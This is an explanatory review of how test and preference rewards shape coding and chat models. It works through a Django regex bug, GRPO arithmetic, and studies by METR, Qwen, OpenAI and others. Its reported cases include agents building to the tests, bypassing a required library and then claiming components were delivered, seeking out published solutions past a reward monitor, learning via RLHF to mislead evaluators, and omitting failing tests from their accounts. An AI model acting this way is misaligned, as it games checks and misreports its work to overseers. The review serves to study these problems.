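# Training AI systems for human legibility and collaboration, beyond passing tests and preference scores

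## What reinforcement learning rewards in coding and chat models

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring procedure assigns the attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of language models usually apply it after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. In coding models, which write and repair software, the reward comes mostly from automated tests. In chat models, it comes mostly from a second model, which developers fit to people's choices between pairs of answers. Neither reward directly measures whether a person can check the work, whether other programmers can extend the code, or whether the help leaves a person able to finish what they set out to do. Researchers working on legibility and collaboration are looking for rewards that measure these things directly.

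A model trains in an RL environment, which consists of a task, the tools and people (real or simulated) that the model can act on, and a grader that turns the outcome into a reward. The grader may be a test suite, some other program, a judge model or a person. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi et al., 2026) surveys more than fifty papers and sorts the rewards into three families by source: deterministic tools such as compilers and tests, comparison with a reference answer, and learned evaluators, whose scores can drift as models change.

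### One training step

A common algorithm for this training is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *CODERL+* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes and then extends. The model writes several solutions to a programming problem, eight in the paper's experiments. The solutions usually differ because the model samples its words with some randomness. The grader runs each one against the test cases and returns a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the solution's "advantage", measures how much better or worse it did than the group average.

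Suppose two of the eight solutions pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing solution has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The algorithm then changes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how probable each next word or word fragment is. This makes the fragments in the passing solutions more probable and those in the failing solutions less probable. To keep the change small, the algorithm limits how much a single update can gain from shifting any one probability, and it penalizes moving away from a reference copy of the model. Jiang and colleagues repeated this for up to 1,000 steps on about 27,000 problems.

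Every part of a solution gets the same advantage, so training reinforces a well-chosen variable name and a careless one equally if they appear in the same passing program. If all eight solutions pass, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, even if some programs are much clearer than others.

### The test reward, followed through one bug

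A test reward depends only on whether the code passes a set of automated tests. A small fix to Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites, shows where such tests come from.

Django has two username validators, pieces of code that check whether a name contains only permitted characters. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse reported that both accept names ending in a line break. The validators compared each name with the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, in which `^` marks the beginning of the name and `$` the end. In Python, however, `$` also matches just before a final line break. Grosse proposed using `\A` and `\Z` instead, which match only at the beginning and end.

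A contributor then wrote a patch and opened a pull request, a proposed change that the codebase's maintainers accept or send back. A reviewer pointed out that the patch's tests did not cover a line break at the start of a name. The contributor found that `^` and `\A` behave identically under the validators' settings, and restored `^` while keeping `\Z`. The pattern in Django's source code is now `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`.

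Django's test file has, for each validator, a list of names to accept (such as "joe" and "René") and a list to reject, which includes "trailingnewline" followed by a line break. The test fails under the old pattern, because the validators accept that last name, and passes under the new one. Other tests in the file check behavior unrelated to the bug, such as the minimum length of a password, and should pass both before and after the fix.

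*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used this before-and-after difference to build tasks. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests with and without each repair and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. In each task, the model receives the text of the issue (195 words on average) and the codebase as it stood before the repair (438,000 lines on average), and must produce a patch. The grader applies the patch and runs the fail-to-pass tests, along with a median of 51 others that check whether existing behaviour still works (called pass-to-pass tests in later work). A patch succeeds only if all of these tests pass. *SWE-World* (2026) gives the corresponding reward of 1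 if every required test passes and 0 if any fails.

Several variants followed. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks, software engineers removed issues that were too vague and tests that were too strict (*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, 2026). *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists other variants that extend the format to more programming languages, issues with images, and longer tasks.

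SWE-bench began as a benchmark, but the same method can also produce training environments. *GLM-5* (2026) and *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), both developers' reports on building coding models, describe automated pipelines that reconstruct real repositories in runnable form and supply fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests for them. Masud and colleagues recommend using tests as the primary reward for this kind of work whenever a repository has them, and other signals as supplements.

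The Django bug is one of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) summarises how two coding agents (models that can search files, edit them and run commands in a loop) dealt with it. Both used the pattern from the bug report, with `\A` and `\Z`, instead of the developers' pattern. The two patterns accept exactly the same names, so the choice between them doesn't affect the test results. One agent compared the old and new patterns on sample names and then ran the 494 tests of Django's login code. The other never ran Django's own tests and submitted three leftover script files along with the repair. None of these differences changes the reward as long as the required tests pass.

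### The preference score

Many requests to a chat model have no test suite. A website owner who asks why the site accepts odd usernames could get a dozen good answers, in different words and at different lengths. Developers therefore show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which outputs a number called the preference score. This score is used to predict which of two answers people would choose. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

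The usual way to fit the reward model, as Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, starts from the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(people choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that, across the collected comparisons, the answer people chose scores higher than the one they rejected. The reward model is usually a language model. Developers remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and attach one that outputs a single number. Once trained, the reward model replaces the test suite as the grader. The chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chat model's weights to make higher-scoring answers more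 likely.

A statistical review with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), notes that comparisons reveal only differences between scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score would leave all the predictions unchanged. A preference score therefore ranks answers without setting a threshold for correctness, whereas a test suite sets one, but only for the behaviour it covers. Each comparison also records only which answer was chosen, so the reward model has to infer from many choices which features of the answers led to them.

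### Three aims that these rewards leave out

Masud and colleagues note that code can behave correctly and still be hard to understand. An answer can also please a rater without helping anyone. The Django bug is small enough to illustrate each missing quality in a few lines.

Legibility is how reliably a given reader can tell from the output alone, in limited time, whether it is correct. If a patch changes `$` to `\Z` and comes with one sentence about how Python treats a final line break, a programmer who knows a little about patterns can confirm it in a minute. A patch that instead keeps `$` and appends `(?!\n)`, a condition that no line break may follow, accepts and rejects the same names, but the reader has to work out how the two parts interact before trusting it. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares legible output to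 a court's written opinion, which sets out the grounds for a decision so that others can find any error in it. The paper measures legibility by how accurately people with little time judged solutions to school mathematics problems, and calls this only one of many possible measures. It also defines a formal counterpart, checkability, in terms of what a checker accepts and rejects. For code, legibility might instead be measured by how well readers can trace what a program does, find a bug in it or summarise its purpose. Because legibility depends on the reader, a patch that is legible to a Django maintainer may be opaque to the website's owner.

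Maintainability is how easily the next author, a person or agent other than the original author, can change or extend the code without breaking it. Suppose the project decides to permit apostrophes in names, such as "o'connell", which both validators now reject. Django's code repeats the pattern in both validators, so the next author has to find and edit two lines. If the code stored the permitted symbols in one place, the next author would only have to edit one line.

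The remaining aim is guidance, which means helping a person through their own task and leaving them able to complete it. For example, a newcomer might want to fix the username bug as a first contribution to Django. An assistant could hand over the patch, or it could suggest trying the old pattern on "joe" plus a line break, ask what the result implies, and then help the newcomer write a test and open the pull request. A grader has to look beyond a single reply to judge such help. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on extended conversations with language models, argues that the quality of a turn depends on how it shapes later turns as well as on its immediate usefulness. A clarifying question may bring out a requirement that the person had not mentioned, and a tutor's hint may change what the student writes next. The survey's formal objective therefore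 adds up the value of every turn in the conversation, where value may mean, for example, correctness, teaching quality or success at the final task.

Meeting one of these aims does not guarantee the others. Clear code, for example, can be hard to extend. Suppose a model repairs the username check by writing out the full corrected pattern in the sign-up form, the script that imports old accounts and the administrators' page. Each copy is a single plain line that a reader can verify at once. But if the next author adds the apostrophe and misses one copy, the site will accept a name in one place and refuse it in another. Conversely, a validator that assembles its pattern from a settings file may need only one edit when the rules change, but a reader has to follow the assembly through several files to confirm that it currently rejects line breaks.

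A clear answer can also leave a person stuck. "Replace `$` with `\Z` in both validators" is correct, and someone who knows Python can check it in seconds, but a newcomer who applies it still has to test the change. One of the agents in Johnson and Helm's example ran into trouble at that stage when two of its test scripts failed because it had not configured Django's settings. It got around this by testing the patterns outside Django. A newcomer who meets the same error with only the one-line answer may well give up. Good guidance is also sometimes a question, which contains no result to verify.

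### Legibility and explainability

Legibility is whether the reader can verify a model's result, while explainability is whether the text reports how the model reached it. People often blur the two by calling anything a model makes clear "explainable". Kirchner and colleagues treat them as complementary and hold that an output can have either without the other. An account of a model's reasoning may be accurate even when the reasoning is wrong, and it may be too complex for anyone to use.

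Both of Johnson and Helm's agents worked from a bug report that already contained the pattern they adopted. An agent could truthfully write "I took this pattern from the bug report", but that would give the reader almost no help in deciding whether the patch works. A short table of sample names, with the old and new patterns' results for each, would let the reader confirm the repair, though it wouldn't show how the agent arrived at it.

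The distinction matters most for step-by-step solutions, because the same text can be used to check an answer or to explain how the model reached it. A reader may be able to confirm every line of a worked solution in mathematics even if the model reached the answer another way. Kirchner and colleagues prioritize checking because they consider correctness more important than understanding in high-stakes settings. That seems right for someone deciding whether to accept a particular patch. But someone who wants to know how the model will behave on the next task, or whether it was aiming to fix the bug or only to pass the tests, also needs an account of its reasoning, which a legible patch does not provide.

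## Why passing tests and winning preferences do not produce readable or cooperative work

Nothing in a test reward pushes a model towards code that a person can read. The arithmetic of a single training step makes this plain. Take a group of eight attempts at one programming problem, five of which pass. The rewards have a mean of 5/8 = 0.625 and a standard deviation of √(0.625 × 0.375) ≈ 0.484. Under GRPO, each attempt therefore gets one of two advantages:

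- passing attempt: (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 ≈ +0.77
- failing attempt: (0 − 0.625) / 0.484 ≈ −1.29

Suppose four of the eight programs are clean, with short functions and descriptive names, and four are tangled. Two of the clean programs pass, and so do three of the tangled ones. All five passing programs get +0.77. A clean program with one small mistake gets −1.29, the same as a hopeless one.

Readability makes no difference among the passing attempts, but training can still change how readable the model's code is, because some styles pass more often than others. In this group, the advantages of the four clean programs add up to about −1.0 and those of the four tangled programs to about +1.0, so the update pushes the model toward tangled code even though nobody scored style. Code that guards against inputs that can never occur is a plausible example. The guards may occasionally save a program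 from failing a test and don't lower the score when they aren't needed, but a reader has to work out whether each one matters.

In *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues found that nine models' successful patches on SWE-bench Verified were consistently longer than the developers' patches that the projects had adopted. But length is only a rough sign of poor legibility, and the comparison can't separate the effect of test rewards from that of the models' other training.

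### When the tests replace the request

People who ask for code often don't say that they want it to be readable. A test score can also miss requirements that they do state, as three Microsoft researchers showed in *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026). They gave coding agents a working data table built with React and told them to reproduce its behaviour in Angular (both are toolkits for building web pages). The instructions required a library, meaning code that other applications can call, with reusable building blocks, and ruled out a monolithic demo.

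The researchers wrote 222 tests that operate the table in a browser. A library displays nothing until some application uses it, so the tests ran against a small demo application. The original React table passes all 222, and a faithful copy would too. Two versions of GitHub's Copilot command-line agent, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, each attempted the task three times under three conditions:

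- The agent never saw the tests, and the researchers ran them afterwards.
- The agent could run the tests while it worked, and saw each test's name and whether it passed. The prompt called them "a development aid, not as the goal".
- The agent could run the tests, but the prompt left out that warning and some of the guidance on how to work.

The researchers then read the code to see whether the demo called the library to select rows, sort, resize columns and move around the grid. Where the demo had its own copy of one of these features, they replaced the library's version with code that does nothing and ran the tests again.

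| Condition | Model | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs in which the demo bypassed the library for at least one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | Claude Opus 4.7 | 165 to 189 | 0 of 3 |
| No tests | GPT-5.5 | 148 to 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Tests, with warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222 in every run | 0 of 3 |
| Tests, with warning | GPT-5.5 | 161, 221 and 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Tests, no warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222 in every run | 2 of 3 |
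| Tests, no warning | GPT-5.5 | 221 or 222 | 3 of 3 |

The run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them. The other eleven runs with access scored almost perfectly whether or not the demo relied on the library. Disabling the resizing code in one GPT-5.5 library left all 29 resizing tests passing, because the demo contained its own copy of that code. The same change broke 12 of the 29 tests for a Claude library that the demo did use. One GPT-5.5 run produced a single 1,758-line file and no library, but its closing message still listed reusable table components as delivered. Another agent had planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe".

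Smaller losses appeared even where the library survived. Without the tests, each of the three Claude runs included the file needed to publish the library, ten or eleven test files of its own, and strict type checking. None of the six runs with the tests included the publishing file or wrote its own tests, and only one kept strict type checking.

Ma and colleagues distinguish this from reward hacking because the tests had no loophole and a correct library passes them. The bypassed libraries would qualify under a broader definition that covers any way of raising a score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. The experiment covered two agents and one task, and the researchers examined finished products, so the results can't show whether training on test rewards caused the behaviour, a question the researchers leave open. Withholding the tests doesn't solve the problem either, since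 the agents that worked without them left out between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. Those agents had checked their work only with small tests of individual pieces of code, and none tried the table in a browser as a user would.

### When the tests are wrong

Ma and colleagues built their tests for the purpose and confirmed that the original passed them. Most training tasks for coding agents instead reuse tests that a developer wrote to check one particular change in an old pull request. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported how often reusing such tests causes problems in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks that the company had recommended to replace SWE-bench Verified. The leading models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

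An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. Investigator agents examined the code and tests for each one, and a researcher then judged 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. Five experienced software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and by their labels 249 (34.1%) were broken. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so any broken tasks the filter missed would raise these figures. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

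The faults were of four main kinds. Some tests were too strict. In the repair to Django's username validators, for example, a test that required the exact pattern in Django's source code would fail a patch that uses `\A` and `\Z` and accepts the same names. Other tests covered too little. If the tests for the same repair left out the name that ends in a line break, they would pass a patch that changed nothing. The other two kinds of fault were in the task description, which might omit a requirement that the tests enforce or point the model towards the wrong behaviour.

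In training, each fault in the tests produces wrong advantages. Suppose an overly strict test fails one of the five correct programs in the group of eight. Four programs now pass, so each passing program gets an advantage of +1 and each failing one gets −1. The rejected correct program therefore gets −1 instead of +0.77. If the tests instead pass one of the three incorrect programs, six programs pass, and the incorrect one gets about +0.58.

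Developers can try to remove such tasks before training. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a judge model built for this purpose by the Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen models. The judge explores a task's codebase, runs commands and reads the tests, then decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. The team compared its verdicts with people's labels using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Different versions of the judge scored 91% to 95% on clarity but only 75% to 81% on whether the tests matched, and the version that scored 81% had seen the software developers' own patch. Poor tasks were especially common among those the model never solved, so some apparently hard problems were faulty.

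Training on the filtered tasks improved an internal Qwen model's results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, but barely changed its results on SWE-bench Verified. The gain on SWE-bench Pro is hard to interpret if about 30% of that benchmark is broken.

Good tests also don't stop an agent from looking up the answer. In the Qwen Team's training data, attempts that retrieved a published solution passed 72% of the time, against 60% for all attempts. The team therefore added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt and lowers the reward when the agent has, for example, searched for the original pull request. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed but triggered the monitor fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. Both figures depend on the monitor, so a pass that used a shortcut it missed would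 count as legitimate. The team kept adding patterns to the monitor during training because the model kept finding new shortcuts.

With these repairs, a pass is better evidence that the code works. But every program that works still gets the same reward, including both the clean and tangled programs in the group of eight. Maintainers also reject some patches that pass every test.

### Why preference scores do not fill the gap

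People can notice clutter that a test suite ignores, but those who provide preference comparisons usually see one reply, read it for a few minutes at most, and move on. They won't have to change the code next month, or discover after an hour that they still can't finish the task. The reward model learns only from their immediate choices, so anything that sways a hurried reader can raise the score, whether or not it helps anyone later. Some researchers now train with rewards based on more than the next reply.

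Answer length is the best-measured early case. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained small Llama models on three sets of preferences: people's choices between long answers to questions (the WebGPT dataset), votes on technical answers at StackExchange, and machine-generated preferences between chat replies. After RLHF, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments) for WebGPT, from 203 to 257 for StackExchange, and from 59 to 94 for the chat replies.

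To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and measured how much the reward rose within each band. Improvement among answers of similar length accounted for 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on the chat replies and 53% on StackExchange. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. On the chat replies, the figures were 64% and 63%.

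Language models judged these comparisons, and such judges may be biased towards long answers. But length alone did not decide the results. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the WebGPT answers won only 48% of the time, even though they were longer than those from the length-trained model.

The length bias was hard to correct. When the researchers rebalanced the WebGPT comparisons so that length no longer favoured one side, the reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Apparently the model had learned little besides length. Another change to the training data roughly halved the correlation between score and length without reducing accuracy, so the bias can be reduced. It still appears in newer systems, however. The Qwen Team found that when a judge model scored web pages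 from their source code and screenshots, the model in training wrote increasingly verbose code. Its output length stayed stable when the judge scored recordings of the page in use.

A persuasive wrong answer may be worse than a long answer that takes more time to check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on human feedback makes people worse at spotting its errors. In one task, a model chose between two answers about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the other, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

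For the passages, the researchers trained the model with two reward models. They fitted one to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies, and the other to people's verdicts on similar arguments. For the programs, they had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so they used the two simplest tests for each problem as a stand-in for the students' quick checks and rewarded any program that passed both.

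| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

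The outputs became hardly any more correct. After training, the incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so the students couldn't follow the logic. They fell back on small tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full suite. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the suite, and its clear structure let people find the mistake.

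Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. This improved correctness, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. The students' confidence in their judgments of programs became better calibrated, but the arguments about passages became unconvincing because the training didn't reward the explanation. Kirchner and colleagues found that training only for correctness made mathematics solutions harder to check, so the effect may depend on the kind of work.

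A later review casts doubt on the results in the table. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. They did not retest the other experiments, and they don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Still, the table's figures are not a reliable estimate of the effect of well-run RLHF. The programming result also isn't evidence about preference scores, because its reward was based on a very limited set of tests.

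Newer evidence supports a narrower claim, that ratings can rise while text becomes more misleading. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. The share of replies with the top rating rose to more than 80%, but on a benchmark about marketplaces, empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression) also became more common. The comparison doesn't replicate the 2024 experiment because it didn't measure whether people became worse at catching errors.

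### Autonomy and working with people

Wang and colleagues think the trouble starts with what researchers set out to build, though better tests and raters would help. In their account, researchers have settled on one objective, an agent that completes software tasks alone. Researchers write harder benchmarks to measure this, design frameworks to raise the scores and build training environments that reward the same thing. Meanwhile, the practical difficulty has moved to explaining a task to an agent, steering it and checking what it produces. They cite surveys in which 84% of developers use AI coding tools and nearly half don't trust the output.

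Two of Wang and colleagues' arguments apply directly to rewards. When an agent writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence, so the user has to check them too. Benchmark tasks are also isolated from one another. SWE-bench contains 850 tasks from Django, but solving one has no effect on any later task, so an agent gains nothing from learning the maintainers' preferences or leaving the code in good order. Wang and colleagues propose measuring collaboration itself. Their definition of verifiability, the expected agreement between a person's verdict and the truth, is close to legibility.

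One objection is that many people use a coding agent because they want the job done without their involvement, and researchers can measure success at a whole task. Wang and colleagues accept that developers sometimes state a broad aim and leave the agent to explore. To the objection that human evaluation costs too much, they answer that researchers can use simulated users and computable measures of complexity and readability. To the objection that capability should come first, they answer that training for autonomy won't produce good collaborators as a by-product.

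The reply is partly right about measurement. The Qwen Team holds that any reward requires a signal that is cheap at training scale. Human expert review is too expensive to meet that condition, while tests meet it but cover only a small part of what people want. Simulated users are cheap, but Wang and colleagues themselves describe current ones as too similar to one another and too cooperative.

Evidence about what users want is thinner. The Qwen Team analysed 535,737 exchanges between senior engineers at its company and a coding assistant, using a model to label the engineers' reactions. Excluding the opening requests, 20.0% of reactions were negative and 3.5% were positive. Of the complaints, 56.6% concerned errors in execution and 21.1% concerned misunderstandings of the request. Most dissatisfied users wanted code that worked, which is a reason to keep improving capability. But the engineers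 reacted during the session, before anyone else had to change the code, so their reactions are weak evidence about maintainability. A test suite would miss many of the misunderstandings because it checks the code against a fixed reading of the request.

People who want an agent to work autonomously still need its work to be legible. Someone who hands over a whole task can't catch mistakes as they happen, as they could by watching each step, and has only the final result and the agent's account of it. That account may leave out information in the agent's own records. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 failures by coding agents. In at least 43 of them, the agent's own test output had named a test that the grader later marked as failed, and later output showed no sign that the agent had fixed it.

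## Measuring the gap between test-passing code and usable code

Before training a model to write more usable code, a developer needs to know how much test results overstate the usefulness of its current code. The most direct check is to ask the codebase's maintainers whether they would accept patches that pass the tests. But maintainers judge each patch before anyone has had to build on it. Researchers can study what happens later by having an agent repeatedly extend its own code and measuring how the code changes.

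### Asking the maintainers

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (which generates documentation) and one on pytest (a testing tool). These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The study had five steps:

1. METR collected patches that five models had already written for these tasks, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It deleted leftover debugging files, like the three scripts that one agent submitted with the Django repair.
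2. It counted every patch that failed the benchmark's tests as a rejection. To check this shortcut, the maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 tasks, and found only one task in which the tests had rejected a valid patch. The 31 were not a random sample.
3. It uploaded the 265 passing patches to private copies of the projects, restored to their state at the time of each issue. With the 31 failing patches, this made 296 AI pull requests.
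4. It added 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged.
5. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub without being told which came from models. For each one, they accepted it or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being ready to merge.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had merged all of them. On average, they rated these patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over small matters on which reviewers differ. The maintainers judged the models' patches just as strictly, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

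Averaged over the five models, the gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points before this adjustment and 24.2 points after it. These two figures are enough to recover the approximate averages behind them. If g is the pass rate and m the acceptance rate, both as percentages of all attempts, then

- g − m = 34.9
- g − m / 0.68 = 24.2

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives m / 0.68 − m = 10.7, so m is about 22.7 and g about 57.6. Out of 100 attempts, about 58 passed the tests and the maintainers accepted about 23. The adjustment raises the 23 to about 33, which leaves the gap of 24, so roughly four in ten test-passing patches would still not be merged.

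Dividing by 0.68 gives the right answer only if maintainers never accept a bad patch and reject good ones equally often whether a human or an AI wrote them. If they accept one bad patch in twenty, the gap would be about 26 points. The small sample of 47 human patches adds more uncertainty. Sampling error alone could put the true baseline between about 55% and 81%, which would make the gap 16 to 30 points. METR's error estimates don't include this uncertainty. Still, the whole range is well above zero, and the gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest.

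METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models' adjusted scores were still roughly half their test scores, so patches that needed only minor polish don't fully explain the gap.

### Why maintainers said no

Maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch:

- **Core functionality:** the patch did not properly fix the issue, or had bugs.
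- **Breaking other code:** the patch fixed the issue but damaged something else.
- **Code quality:** the patch was, for example, verbose or ignored the project's standards.

All three came up, along with some uncategorised rejections. The gap therefore combines two problems. Some patches didn't work, and better tests would have caught them. Others worked, but the maintainers didn't want to keep the code. Adding a code-quality score to the reward would address only the second problem.

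The gap also changes estimates of how long a task a model can handle. METR calculates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon was about 50 minutes when the tests determined success and about 8 minutes when the maintainers did. These figures are rough because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

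METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. One comment from a maintainer might have been enough to make some of the rejected patches acceptable, and METR expects that better prompts would fix many of the quality problems. The review was also not fully realistic. Maintainers had no continuous integration, which automatically runs tests and style checks on each proposed change, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was released in September 2025.

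METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. This made the study more lenient toward the models, and an earlier study suggests that the leniency matters. In August 2025, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's patches passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 patches, four of which had passed, and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

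All four passing patches lacked adequate tests. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or type errors, two had other quality problems, and one did not work properly despite passing. The reviewers estimated that a passing patch would take 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the time the original work had taken. Four patches are too few to support a percentage, and the reviewers were neither blinded nor maintainers of the projects. Still, the later study told its reviewers to ignore inadequate tests, which were the most common fault in these patches.

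### Making agents extend their own code

A maintainer can predict that a patch will cause trouble later, but can't confirm it from a single review. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) instead has an agent repeatedly extend its own code. The benchmark has 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. At the first checkpoint of each problem, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives a new specification and the code it wrote before, but no record of its earlier conversation.

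One problem asks for a tool that searches source code, in five checkpoints:

1. Search Python files for exact text or simple patterns.
2. Add support for JavaScript and C++.
3. Search by the structure of the code as well as its text.
4. Add rules for selecting code, and automatic fixes.
5. Add support for Go, Rust and Java.

An agent that scatters details of Python throughout its first version will have to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth, while one that keeps each language's details in one place can add a language by writing one new component. The specifications describe only what the program should do, and the agent can't see the tests, because instructions on how to organise the code or visible tests could give away a good design. The agent also always continues from its own code, since early mistakes would have no consequences if the researchers replaced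 it with a clean solution between checkpoints.

Alongside the tests, Orlanski and colleagues compute two measures from the code itself. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. It builds on cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and goes up with each added branch or loop. Each function gets a mass,

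mass = CC × √(lines of code),

and erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a CC above 10.

Suppose the search tool has one large function with a CC of 16 and 100 lines, and four small ones with a CC of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 16 × 10 = 160, and each small one has a mass of 4 × 5 = 20. Erosion is 160 / 240, or about 0.67. If the agent handles the new rules by adding branches to the large function until it has a CC of 24 and 144 lines, its mass rises to 288 and erosion rises to 0.78. If the agent instead puts the new logic in two more small functions like the first four, erosion falls to 0.57.

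The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated elsewhere in the program or flagged by one of 137 rules for wasteful code. If a 1,000-line program has 300 duplicated lines and 250 flagged lines, and 110 lines are both, its verbosity is (300 + 250 − 110) / 1,000 = 0.44.

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, none of which passed every test at every checkpoint of any problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed all tests, including those from earlier checkpoints, at 14.8% of checkpoints. Erosion rose during 77% of attempts and verbosity during 75.5%. On average, the agents' code was about twice as eroded and verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python repositories. In Claude Opus 4.7's code for one problem, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The function handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, and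 the model never moved the repeated logic into a separate function.

Neither measure directly shows that the code had become harder to extend. Erosion depends on a cut-off, so splitting a function with a CC of 12 into two arbitrary halves would lower the score without making the code easier to work with. As the problems went on, the share of checkpoints at which agents passed all the tests of explicitly specified behaviour fell from 64.6% to 35.5%, and the cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. But the later specifications may also be harder in themselves. A clearer test would start some agents from their own code and others from a clean version at the same checkpoint, then compare how they did on the next one.

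### Asking for better code

A developer might reasonably try asking for cleaner code before training a model to write it. Orlanski and colleagues compared a basic prompt, which only told the agent to solve the problem and keep track of the software packages it needed, with two alternatives. One listed habits of verbose and over-engineered code to avoid, and the other required a written plan before any code. The table shows the effect of the list, with each figure averaged over the checkpoints.

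| Model | Erosion, basic prompt → list | Verbosity, basic prompt → list | Fully correct checkpoints, basic prompt → list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

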